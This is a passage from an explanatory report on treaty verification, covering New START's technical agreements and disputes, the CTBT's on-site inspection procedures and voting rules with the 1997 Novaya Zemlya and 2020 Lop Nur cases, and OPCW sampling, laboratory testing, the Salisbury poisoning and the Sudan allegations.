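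Agreement No. 7 mainly addressed the hosts' concern. It changed the American equipment list to two neutron detectors, with counting times of 5 to 150 seconds, and two electronic counters. A neutron count can help show whether an object contains nuclear material, but other kinds of radiation can reveal more about what a warhead is made of. If the hosts discovered that an inspector's detector could measure radiation other than neutrons, it was therefore treated as inoperable and had to leave the country. This applied whether they discovered it on arrival, during a check that the detector worked, or during the inspection.

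Both sides could also seal the carrying cases, and they had to remove the seals together. If a seal broke on the way to a base, the leaders of the inspectors and the escorts decided together whether the team could still use the detector. Either side could ask for another check of the detector, at a place the host chose. Maintenance was allowed only at the point of entry, with the hosts watching, and repairs only outside the country.

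With these rules agreed in advance, an argument about the instrument was less likely to become an argument about the warheads.

### Flight data

A missile on a test flight transmits data about its performance, known as telemetry. New START required the two sides to exchange some of this data by mutual agreement, for an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year. The exchange was meant to help each side better understand the other's missiles, and none of the treaty's three limits depended on it.

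Every year, the Bilateral Consultative Commission had to discuss how many launches the two sides would share data on. From 2012 to 2019, each *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the same number, one launch by each side from the previous year. Each government then chose which of its own launches to share data on. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) includes a photograph of the heads of the delegations, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing the second of these decisions in Geneva.

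Both sides had to agree on how many launches to share data from, so the less willing side in effect set the number. It is therefore not surprising that they shared data from one launch out of a possible five. Under Agreement No. 2, the recording had to begin when the first-stage motor ignited, but it could stop once the last stage received the command to release the mechanism that carries the warheads. How the missile then aimed and released the warheads stayed secret.

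The delegations also had to make sure they could read what they received, so Agreement No. 3 lets each side buy the other's playback equipment. The Russian list had one device, made in St. Petersburg, with software and documents in Russian. The American list included a device from Silver Spring, Maryland, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

The Protocol originally required the yearly discussion within 65 days of 1 January. In October 2015 the delegations used Article XV to extend the deadline to 120 days. They signed every later decision in April, after the old deadline but within the new one. Without the change, they would have had to hold an earlier session or break the 65-day rule each year over a matter they did not dispute.

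### Launchers and bombers that Russia said could be converted back

The most serious technical dispute concerned launchers and bombers that the United States had stopped counting. New START allowed a government to remove a launcher or bomber from its totals by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons. The U.S. Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and the Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

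When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. This total excluded 97 that it had converted, and Russia's foreign ministry objected that it could not confirm these were incapable of nuclear use. Including them would have raised the total to 897, well over the limit. Russia also objected to four silos that the United States had relabelled as training silos.

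Both governments knew how many launch tubes and bombers the United States had converted. Their dispute was almost entirely about what it takes to make a weapon incapable of nuclear use. Russia held that its inspectors had to be able to confirm that a launcher or bomber was incapable, and that a change the Americans could later undo did not meet that standard. The United States answered that it had followed the Protocol, which required it to make the weapons incapable of nuclear use but did not require the change to be irreversible.

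The treaty's text gives the American reading some support. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the rules for conversion and elimination as far less demanding than those of START. An agreed statement in the Protocol also provided for two exhibitions of five former missile silos in California that the United States had converted for missile defence, the first to confirm the conversion and the second to confirm that nobody had reversed it. The second exhibition would have made little sense if every conversion had to be permanent.

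Russia had a reasonable argument too. The treaty allowed inspections to confirm that a conversion had taken place, but that does little good if inspectors cannot tell whether a disabled tube would work again after a short time in a shipyard. A limit on launchers exists partly to stop a government from adding weapons quickly when relations turn bad, so if 97 of them can return to nuclear service, it matters how long that would take.

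The delegations discussed the dispute in the commission for years without publishing an agreement on it. They had the authority to adopt an additional measure, as they had done for the Trident covers, but this time a solution would have required one side to give up something it valued. A more thorough conversion would have made it harder for the United States to expand its forces after the treaty ended. If Russia had dropped its objection, it would have accepted a total it believed was nearly 100 too low. There was no arbiter, so each government could keep its own interpretation.

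For a while the two governments kept the treaty in force despite the disagreement. In February 2021 they extended New START for five years without changing its text, and the US secretary of state noted that his government had found Russia in compliance every year since 2011. But Russia maintained its complaint. On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, the Russian delegation in Geneva listed its "unresolved claim" about the conversions among the reasons for having suspended the treaty. The same day, the American delegation said that the United States retained non-deployed nuclear capacity that the president could decide to use. It did not mention the converted launchers, but Russia had been worried about spare capacity of that kind.

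### The range of the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, posed an even harder measurement problem. Its Special Verification Commission also consisted of government delegations and worked by agreement. New START's negotiators drew on that commission's experience when designing their own.

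In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, below the 500-kilometre limit. American officials said that Russia had flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. The Special Verification Commission met on the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not settle it.

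The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until it ran out of fuel. An inspector cannot determine that distance by looking at a parked missile. In January 2019 Russia displayed the disputed missile's container and launcher to foreign military officers near Moscow, but the Americans stayed away because they did not regard the display as proof of range. The United States did not publish its tracking data either, so other governments had to decide which country to believe. The two countries never arranged a joint measurement of the missile's range, although they had arranged one for nuclear test yields in 1988.

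The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. The dispute began over whether the 9M729 missile had flown more than 500 kilometres, a factual question that the commission had no way to answer. The two sides had no shared demonstration, agreed benchmark or measurement that both could watch, all of which they had for the Trident covers.

### How the commission stopped working

New START's commission last met in October 2021, before Russia suspended the treaty. The two governments could not agree on how to restart the inspections that the pandemic had halted.

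The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022. On 8 August, Russia exempted all its inspectable facilities, using a clause of the Protocol meant for exceptional cases. In a statement reprinted by the NPT Briefing Book, Russia argued that Western sanctions had made inspections one-sided. Normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and Russian crews faced new visa requirements in transit countries, while American inspectors had no such trouble getting to Russia. Russia also pointed to the number of COVID-19 cases in the United States and described the exemption as temporary.

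The commission had been designed for practical problems like this one. Its earlier agreements had covered less important matters than visas and flight routes. The two governments planned a session in Cairo for late November 2022, but Russia postponed it shortly before it was due to start.

On 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections and for failing to convene the commission in the required time. Either side had the right to a session on request, but this right was useful only if the other side attended. Whether Russia had to attend was itself a dispute about compliance, and only the commission, which Russia was not attending, had the authority to resolve it.

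President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. The United States called it legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by every obligation in the treaty. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but Putin insisted that Russia was not withdrawing. Russia later defended the suspension by calling American conduct a material breach, which is a ground for suspending a treaty under general international law. It cited NATO's aim of a strategic defeat for Russia, Ukrainian strikes on bases covered by the treaty, American missile defence, and the converted launchers. Even a well-functioning technical commission could have dealt only with the complaint about the launchers.

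The United States responded with countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break an agreement but that international law permits in response to another state's breach, provided they are proportionate and reversible. It withheld its half-yearly data in March 2023. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about the movement and status of its weapons, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It also stopped sharing flight data. This step hardly needed a legal justification, because the treaty required the two sides to exchange flight data only for the number of launches agreed by the commission, and the commission was not meeting.

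Both governments said they would still keep to the three main limits. The United States published its own totals in May 2023 and continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But neither side could check the other's figures on the ground any longer.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not propose to resume inspections. Washington had not accepted by 5 February 2026, when the treaty ended. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

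The United States and Russia were far apart on a successor to New START when it expired. The United States wanted a new agreement that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and limit China's growing arsenal. Russia asked whether the American delegation had brought an official invitation to negotiate. It wanted relations to improve first, and said that any talks among more than two states would have to include Britain and France. Neither government proposed a replacement for the commission in its statement.

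## Who decides whether a nuclear test inspection goes ahead, and what it found?

New START's commission could act only when both governments agreed, so a government accused of breaking the treaty could block any decision. The CTBT removes that veto by having the test ban organisation's Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, decide by vote. A state that suspects a secret nuclear test can ask for an on-site inspection, and the council votes on the request. It later considers whether the inspectors' report shows a violation.

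The treaty sets many of its deadlines in hours, but nobody has ever had to meet one, because the treaty is not in force and no such inspection has taken place. The only evidence of how the system would perform comes from field exercises and disputed signals, such as those near Novaya Zemlya in 1997 and Lop Nur in 2020.

### Who records and who judges

The International Monitoring System collects the data. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, it has 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that monitor the ocean for explosions. The host countries own and operate the stations under the authority of the CTBTO's staff, the Technical Secretariat. Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously, and the other 120 send theirs on request.

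The International Data Centre, which is part of the Secretariat, uses software and human analysts to turn these recordings into lists of events. It estimates each event's location and other characteristics, with uncertainties. It then screens the events against agreed criteria and marks those that look like natural events or non-nuclear human activity. The published list shows numerically how well each event meets the criteria. An event that doesn't meet them stays on the list, but the centre does not label it a nuclear test.

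The centre has no authority to decide what an event was. Under the treaty's Protocol, its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and the member states make those judgements. A government can ask the centre to apply the government's own screening criteria, run its software or help its experts identify the source of a signal. The output then counts as the government's product, not the organisation's, even when the centre's staff did much of the work.

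The treaty does not explain this restriction, but there are good reasons for it. A seismic signal may show that something exploded, but proving that the explosion was nuclear usually takes radioactive traces. Governments also have satellite images and other intelligence that the data centre lacks. And if the staff called an event a nuclear test, they would be accusing a state of breaking the treaty, while relying on stations owned by the governments they accuse.

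The drawback is that no neutral body gives a verdict. Every member state has equal access to the data, but a country with few seismologists may trust an ally's interpretation. An AI testing body under the same restriction could report that a model had completed 26 of 100 exercises, but not that the developer had broken the agreement.

### From a question to a request

A government that suspects another state of a nuclear test can start by asking it for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question. The other state then has 48 hours to reply, and the council has another 24 hours to pass on the answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can ask for more information and then for a meeting of the council.

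States should ask questions first "whenever possible", but a state can go straight to requesting an inspection if it explains why it skipped that step.

The request must rest on data from the monitoring system, on a government's own technical intelligence, or on both, so an informer's story would not be enough by itself. It must give the event's estimated time, position and depth, a map of the area to inspect, and all the data it is based on. Having to hand over the data could deter a government with good evidence, because the data may reveal how well its sensors work. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States never published its tracking data.

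Once a request arrives, the timetable is short.

| Latest time after the request arrives | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The Director-General sends it to the accused state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General sends it to the council and all other member states |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors reach the accused state's point of entry |
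| 9 days | They begin work in the inspection area |

The Director-General must also immediately ask the accused state for an explanation, which it has 72 hours to give. If it uses all 72, council members will have a day or less to consider its answer before they vote. The Secretariat must start preparing the inspection before the vote, as soon as the request is in order, and stops if the council turns the request down.

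Inspectors have to hurry because the evidence fades. They look for aftershocks, which die away, and for radioactive gases, which decay. One of the most useful gases is argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock, and half of it decays in 35 days.

### Thirty votes out of 51

The CTBT has a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 council members vote for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule for inspections that one state demands of another, which go ahead unless enough council members vote to stop them.

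An inspection needs votes in favour from 30 of the council's 51 members, so any 22 can block it by abstaining or staying away, without having to argue that the request is weak. The accuser and the accused may both take part in the discussion, but "without voting". If both are council members, the accuser needs 30 votes from the other 49.

The council's seats are divided among six regions: ten each for Africa and for North America and Western Europe; nine for Latin America and the Caribbean; eight for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East; and seven each for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and South Asia. No two regions together have enough seats to block an inspection, but any three do, and any four have enough to approve one. Members of the same region, such as Iran and Israel or China and Japan, may disagree strongly.

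At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and criteria such as the number of monitoring stations they host. This makes it likely that some members will understand the data. It also gives seats to some of the states most likely to make or face an accusation.

After the first vote, the rules change from one decision to the next.

| Decision | What happens if nobody votes | Votes needed for a different outcome |
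|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | It does not start | 30 to start it |
| Continue after the progress report | It continues | 26 to stop it |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 to allow it |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 to extend it |
| Accept the team's advice to end early | It ends | 34 to keep it going |

The inspectors must send the progress report within 25 days of the council's approval. The council then has 72 hours to stop the inspection. It also has 72 hours to decide on any proposal to drill, or to extend or end the inspection. An extension can add up to 70 days, for a maximum inspection length of 130 days.

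Suppose that on every question 24 members favour the inspection, 12 oppose it and 15 abstain. The inspection would not be approved, because approval needs 30 votes. If the council had already approved it and support then fell to 24, the inspection would continue after the vote on the progress report, because only 12 members want to stop it. The team could not drill or stay beyond 60 days, because each of those needs 26 votes. If the inspectors advised ending early, the inspection would end, because the members who wanted it to continue would need 34 votes.

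Which side has to lobby therefore depends on how abstentions count. Before an inspection, they help the accused, so the accuser has to persuade governments that might prefer not to take sides. After the progress report, they help the inspectors instead, and the accused state has to find 26 governments willing to vote openly to stop the inspection. This makes it hard to start an inspection on thin evidence, and also hard for a state to have one called off because the inspectors are close to finding something.

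The treaty also uses penalties to discourage frivolous or abusive requests. The council can make the accuser pay for the preparations and can suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council, but only if it rejected the request or ended the inspection on those grounds.

### What the inspectors may do

The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The team can have at most 40 people in the country, except during drilling, and none of them can be from the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The inspected state should normally agree, and the inspectors record any refusal in their report.

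In the first 25 days the inspectors can photograph the area, measure radioactivity, take samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for aftershocks. They also have the right to fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, at no more than 1,500 metres. The vote on the progress report decides whether the inspection continues. If it does, the inspectors can use more intrusive methods, such as ground-penetrating radar and active seismic surveys, to find underground cavities. They can also ask to enter most buildings, which they could not do earlier.

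The inspected state can limit access considerably. It can cover equipment, restrict measurements to what is relevant to a nuclear explosion, and close off sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, up to 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5% of the largest possible inspection area. If the inspectors can show that they need to enter a closed site, the state must admit some of them, but they have to negotiate the conditions. The Protocol gives the state the final decision on access, but the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, and it must not use these protections to hide a violation.

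A state with something to hide could still place its closed site over the 4 square kilometres of most interest to inspectors. But the restriction would be on record, because the inspection report must describe how much access the team had and what alternatives it was given.

The inspectors analyse samples on site whenever possible, and the inspected state's representatives may watch and keep a portion. The team can send samples abroad only if it shows that they cannot be analysed there, and at least two designated laboratories must then test them. Their results go to the inspected state for comment before the council and the other members receive them, with details of the equipment and methods used.

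### After the report

The inspectors report what they did, what they found and how far the inspected state cooperated. If they disagree, they can attach their differing observations. The treaty calls for factual findings and does not authorise the inspectors to declare a violation.

The inspected state sees a draft of the inspection report and has 48 hours to comment. The Director-General must include the state's proposed changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments to the report. This lets the inspected state correct mistakes and bargain over the wording. The accuser has no equivalent right to comment on the draft, although the Director-General later circulates both states' assessments.

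The council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. The treaty sets no deadline for this. It also sets no special majority, so the general rule for matters of substance applies, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. This makes it harder for the council to find a violation than to approve an inspection. Eighteen members can block a finding by withholding their votes, even if the inspectors found fresh fission products underground.

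The council can ask a state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state does not, the Conference, where every member has a vote, can restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty, but the treaty forbids expelling it. For serious violations, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, but each government would decide whether to adopt them. The Conference, or the council in urgent cases, can also take the matter to the United Nations.

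A dispute about what the treaty means or how it applies can go to the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides consent. The council and the Conference can each ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Neither route would delay an inspection, because the article on disputes does not affect the inspection rules.

The council's decisions are therefore more binding than anything New START's commission could produce against one party's will. A member state has a legal duty to admit inspectors even if it voted against the inspection. If it turned them away, the organisation could only report the refusal and leave the consequences to governments.

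### What the field exercises can show

The organisation has practised inspections using real equipment in scenarios involving fictional countries. It held its first large exercise in 2008 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and a second in 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan. The Jordanian exercise lasted five weeks, so participants had to shorten a procedure that could take months.

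Exercises like these can show whether a team can reach a remote area quickly, find planted clues and negotiate access with people playing the inspected state. They are much less informative about how governments would act, because the people playing the inspected state have no real warheads to protect, and no exercise can show whether 30 governments would vote to send inspectors to China or the United States.

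### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet Union had used these Arctic islands for nuclear tests, and the Americans had already noticed activity at the test site that month. Some US officials suspected a nuclear explosion, but Russia said it was an earthquake.

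Closer analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller event followed a few hours later in roughly the same place, as an aftershock would. In November, a panel convened by the CIA concluded that the August event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on the islands.

The stations had recorded the signal well enough for experts to locate it, and the location weakened the accusation more than any argument about intentions did. It ruled out the test site without an inspection. If the treaty had been in force, a hasty request for an inspection centred on that site would have sent the team to the wrong place, because an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across.

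### Lop Nur, 2020

The signal from western China on 22 June 2020 was much weaker. At magnitude 2.75, the ground moves less than a fifth as much as at magnitude 3.5, measured at the same distance. The size of the explosion that would produce such a signal depends on the rock and on whether anyone muffled the blast.

The American case became more detailed and more cautious during February 2026. On 17 February, Yeaw told a Washington audience that there was "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion. On 23 February, he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the event was "a probable explosion", according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal fitted a single blast and was not typical of mining, where crews often set off many charges in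 sequence.

China's ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated his government's denial at the same meeting and said China had never violated the treaty. In the remarks the press quoted, neither he nor the Chinese embassy in Washington proposed another cause for the signal.

Deccan Chronicle identifies the Kazakh station behind the American claim as PS23, which is part of the International Monitoring System. The United States and the test ban organisation therefore reached different conclusions from the same station's data, although Yeaw said he had also looked at other data. The treaty's design leads to this kind of disagreement, because it shares the data among governments and leaves each of them free to interpret the data.

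Floyd reported two events, at approximately 40.65° north, 89.22° east and 41.08° north, 89.63° east, about 59 kilometres apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. In 1997 a similar distance from a test site helped to clear Russia of suspicion. Distance is weaker evidence here because signals this small are hard to locate, as NORSAR found.

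Other evidence has not settled the question. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing conclusive in satellite images of the site. A search of several geological databases found no event there that day. The closest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event later in the day, about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep, which was probably unrelated. The lack of a recorded event does little to clear China, because public databases can easily miss an event of magnitude 2.75.

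Independent experts did not immediately accept the American interpretation, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by 17 February. This lack of confirmation would have mattered under the treaty, because the United States would have had to persuade 30 other governments within four days to approve an inspection.

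The United States would also have had to decide where to send the inspectors. An area that included both of Floyd's locations would exceed the 50-kilometre limit, and one centred on the test site might include neither. The Americans would have needed a better estimate of the location, or enough confidence in their other evidence to choose one area and defend it in the council.

More seismic stations near Lop Nur would make the next dispute easier to resolve. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada test site. The treaty would not automatically fix this, because adding a station to the network requires the agreement of the states directly affected. Governments can also improve detection through experiments like the American chemical explosion of September 2026.

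An inspection now would find much less than one in the summer of 2020 would have. By the time the United States made its accusation public, any argon-37 from that June had decayed for more than 58 half-lives, leaving practically none. A cavity might still be there, and drilling might recover longer-lived radioactive material. But even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow, China would have a strong legal objection to an inspection, because the sole purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a state has violated the treaty's ban on nuclear explosions, and that ban was not in force in June 2020.

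## How does the OPCW deal with a contested chemical finding?

The OPCW has carried out real inspections since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, whereas the test ban organisation has only rehearsed its own. OPCW inspectors have often gone to places where governments disagreed about what had happened. Member states have also voted on what to do about the results, and these votes have caused more difficulties than the chemistry.

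### From the ground to the laboratory

A chemist working for the OPCW usually has to say whether a particular chemical is in a sample, not how much of it there is, which removes disputes over the amount. Upland and Lowland might argue over whether there are 212 milligrams of salt or 205, but any confirmed trace of a nerve agent needs explaining, because nerve agents do not occur in nature.

According to *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from the OPCW's own laboratory, inspectors typically collect 250 grams of soil or 250 millilitres of water and divide the sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, which it can use to check the inspectors' work. The inspectors use two for analysis on site and set aside the other five in case outside laboratories need them. Several laboratories can therefore test this split sample independently. Inspectors seal the containers so that any tampering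 will show, and they keep a written record, known as the chain of custody, of everyone who handles them.

The main instrument separates the chemicals in a mixture and records the masses of their fragments. The chemists compare these patterns with a database of about 5,000 compounds. If a company wants to protect trade secrets, the inspectors can run the instrument in a restricted mode, which makes it harder to identify what else is in the sample. According to the poster, impurities and false positives are the biggest problem, because wrongly reporting a banned chemical can have political consequences.

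If the head of the inspection team recommends further analysis, the sealed portions go to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands and then to at least two designated laboratories, which are outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. According to slides by Atas for a Turkish conference on chemical and other hazards, the OPCW's staff give the samples new codes and add a control and a blank before sending them on. The control contains a chemical that the staff put in it, and the blank should contain nothing of interest. The codes keep the laboratories from knowing which sample is which.

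| Real sample | Control | Blank | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent found | Known chemical found | Clean | The finding is sound |
| Nothing found | Known chemical found | Clean | The laboratory's methods work, so the agent is probably absent |
| Nothing found | Known chemical missed | Clean | The laboratory may have missed the agent as well |
| Agent found | Known chemical found | Agent found | Something contaminated the samples |

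These checks cannot show where a sample came from. If Lowland's chemist had filled the bottle from a drain behind a salt works, ten excellent laboratories would all have confirmed 212 milligrams per litre, and the figure would still have been wrong for the river.

### Testing the laboratories

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard and keep passing the OPCW's tests of sample handling, analysis and report writing. Laboratories that analyse blood and other biomedical samples need a separate designation.

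In a proficiency test, each laboratory has 15 days to identify undisclosed chemicals in the samples it receives. It must support each identification with at least two different techniques that agree, at least one of which must give a detailed chemical fingerprint such as a mass spectrum. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that was not in the sample, because such an error in a real investigation could start an international crisis.

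OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) defines success as three As, or two As and a B, in a laboratory's last three tests. In March 2026, the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries and had temporarily suspended four of them, about one in seven. The ratings show four laboratories below this standard, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples until it recovers its standing.

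The list includes two laboratories in Russia, two in China, two in the United States and one in Iran. Both Russian laboratories scored an A in each of their last three tests. A government that disputes a finding may therefore employ chemists who know exactly how its accusers' samples were tested and could point out any flaws in the method. But the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, chooses which laboratories receive a sample, so no state can insist that its own laboratory be one of them.

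The Convention has no special procedure for cases where two designated laboratories disagree. It requires at least two laboratories to analyse the samples, and it requires the staff to compile the results and describe the laboratories' methods in the inspection report. The staff could send a spare portion of a sample to a third laboratory, but that result would not automatically decide the matter, whereas a referee laboratory's result would in some trade disputes. The UN's report on the 2013 sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, printed side by side the results of two OPCW laboratories, which differed on some samples. Faint traces can produce such differences when one laboratory's method is more sensitive, so one positive and one negative result do not necessarily mean that either laboratory made a mistake.

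### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain said the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. Britain then asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW's team collected its own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. Its report of 12 April confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it.

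Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, which PBS identifies as the one in Spiez, Switzerland. PBS reports his claim that the samples contained the agent BZ and one of its precursors, a chemical used to make it. BZ incapacitates people rather than killing them, and Lavrov said that NATO countries had held it while Russia never had. According to RFE/RL, he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. He said the report also listed A-234, a Novichok agent, but argued that its purity and concentration were suspicious so long after the attack.

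The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied at an Executive Council meeting on 18 April. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), he explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put the precursor, known as 3Q, in the control sample. The two designated laboratories that received the control had found and reported the precursor, as they were supposed to. He said it had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team in Salisbury".

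The control showed that both laboratories could find a chemical they had not been told to look for, which made their other results more credible. It could also explain Lavrov's claim, because anyone reading a leaked laboratory report without the key to the sample codes could easily mistake a chemical in the control for one from Salisbury. The staff's choice of 3Q also helped, because if they had put a Novichok in the control, critics could have said that it had contaminated the real samples.

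The explanation was less complete for anyone who did not trust the OPCW's staff. Lavrov had spoken of BZ as well as its precursor. Üzümcü said that the laboratories had identified no other chemical, but he would not release their full reports because the OPCW keeps the laboratories' identities secret. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes Andreas Bucher, the Spiez laboratory's spokesman, as saying that the laboratory's contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything about the samples. The laboratory did say publicly that it had no doubt about Britain's identification of a Novichok.

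Confidentiality protects laboratories, particularly those in small countries, from pressure. But it also meant the OPCW had to ask governments to take its word about what was in a control sample it had prepared itself. Its answer would have been much easier to check if it had given a sealed description of the control to someone outside the organisation before the laboratories reported.

On 4 April, before the results were in, Russia had asked the Executive Council to support a joint British and Russian inquiry. The proposal needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the council's 41 members, but only six voted in favour, with 15 against and 17 abstaining. Russia argued that a state accused of a violation should see the evidence and help examine it. Britain replied that a suspect could not also be an investigator. New START's commission gave both sides an equal role like the one Russia wanted, and its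 members could do nothing when they disagreed.

The finding still affected the rules. In November 2019 the member states agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia, even though the governments still disagreed about who had used a Novichok agent in Salisbury.

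### Asking for an explanation

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for an explanation, which is due within ten days. During the Salisbury dispute, Russia complained that Britain had demanded an answer in little more than a day instead of the ten the Convention allows. A state can also ask through the Executive Council, whose members come from every region and serve two-year terms. The steps and the council's own deadlines are the same as in the test ban treaty, but the other state again has ten days to answer.

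If the state that raised the question asks for further clarification, the council may have the Director-General convene a group of experts to examine the available evidence and write a factual report. If that state still has doubts 60 days after first going to the council, or considers the matter urgent, it can ask for a special session of the Conference, where all 193 member states have a vote.

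These deadlines guarantee an answer, but the answer may contain little information. The United States concluded in April 2025 that Sudan's armed forces had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. Several states asked Sudan for clarification through the OPCW. According to allAfrica's *Soudan*, Sudan told the Executive Council in July 2025 that it rejected the use of chemical weapons, had set up a national committee to investigate, and needed the technical data behind the accusation. It also said the United States was willing to provide the data within weeks.

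The dispute was still unresolved a year later. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States imposed a second round of sanctions, rejected the national committee as a substitute for independent verification, and demanded that Sudan give inspectors unrestricted access. The United States also questioned whether Sudan should sit on the council considering its case. In October 2026 the European Union noted that the council was still handling the matter under the clarification procedure, according to Sky News Arabia's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تضع السودان تحت المراقبة*.

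In November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that "no detailed information has been shared with the Secretariat" (her staff). allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that she asked governments with evidence to provide it, in confidence if necessary. At the same meeting the members elected five other African states to the council. Sudan lost its seat, but after 16 months of questions the OPCW had no sample to test.

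### The inspection nobody has asked for

The Convention has a much stronger tool than a list of questions. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. The procedure is fast and strongly favours the accuser:

1. The accuser sends its request, with the information behind it, to the Executive Council and the Director-General.
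2. The Director-General checks that it is complete, and the staff start preparing at once.
3. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and only on the grounds that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.
4. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.
5. The inspectors must be inside the requested site within 108 hours of arriving in the country, and have up to 84 hours there unless both sides agree on more.

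Under the OPCW's red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. Abstentions therefore help the country that requested the inspection. They have the opposite effect under the test ban treaty's green-light rule, which requires members to vote for an inspection before it can proceed. If 20 OPCW council members voted to stop an inspection, six supported it and 15 abstained, it would go ahead.

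Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, which makes an inspection even harder to stop when both sit on the council. Opponents would then need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, so the inspection would go ahead if nine members didn't vote to stop it. The main deterrent to reckless accusations is that the council can later consider making an accuser pay some of the costs if it abused the procedure.

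As under the test ban treaty, the inspected state can protect unrelated secrets, the inspectors report how much access they had, and the council then considers whether anyone broke the rules. The available penalties are also similar.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. OPCW inspectors have practised them but never carried out a real one. The voting rule is very unlikely to be the reason, because almost any request backed by some evidence would survive the vote.

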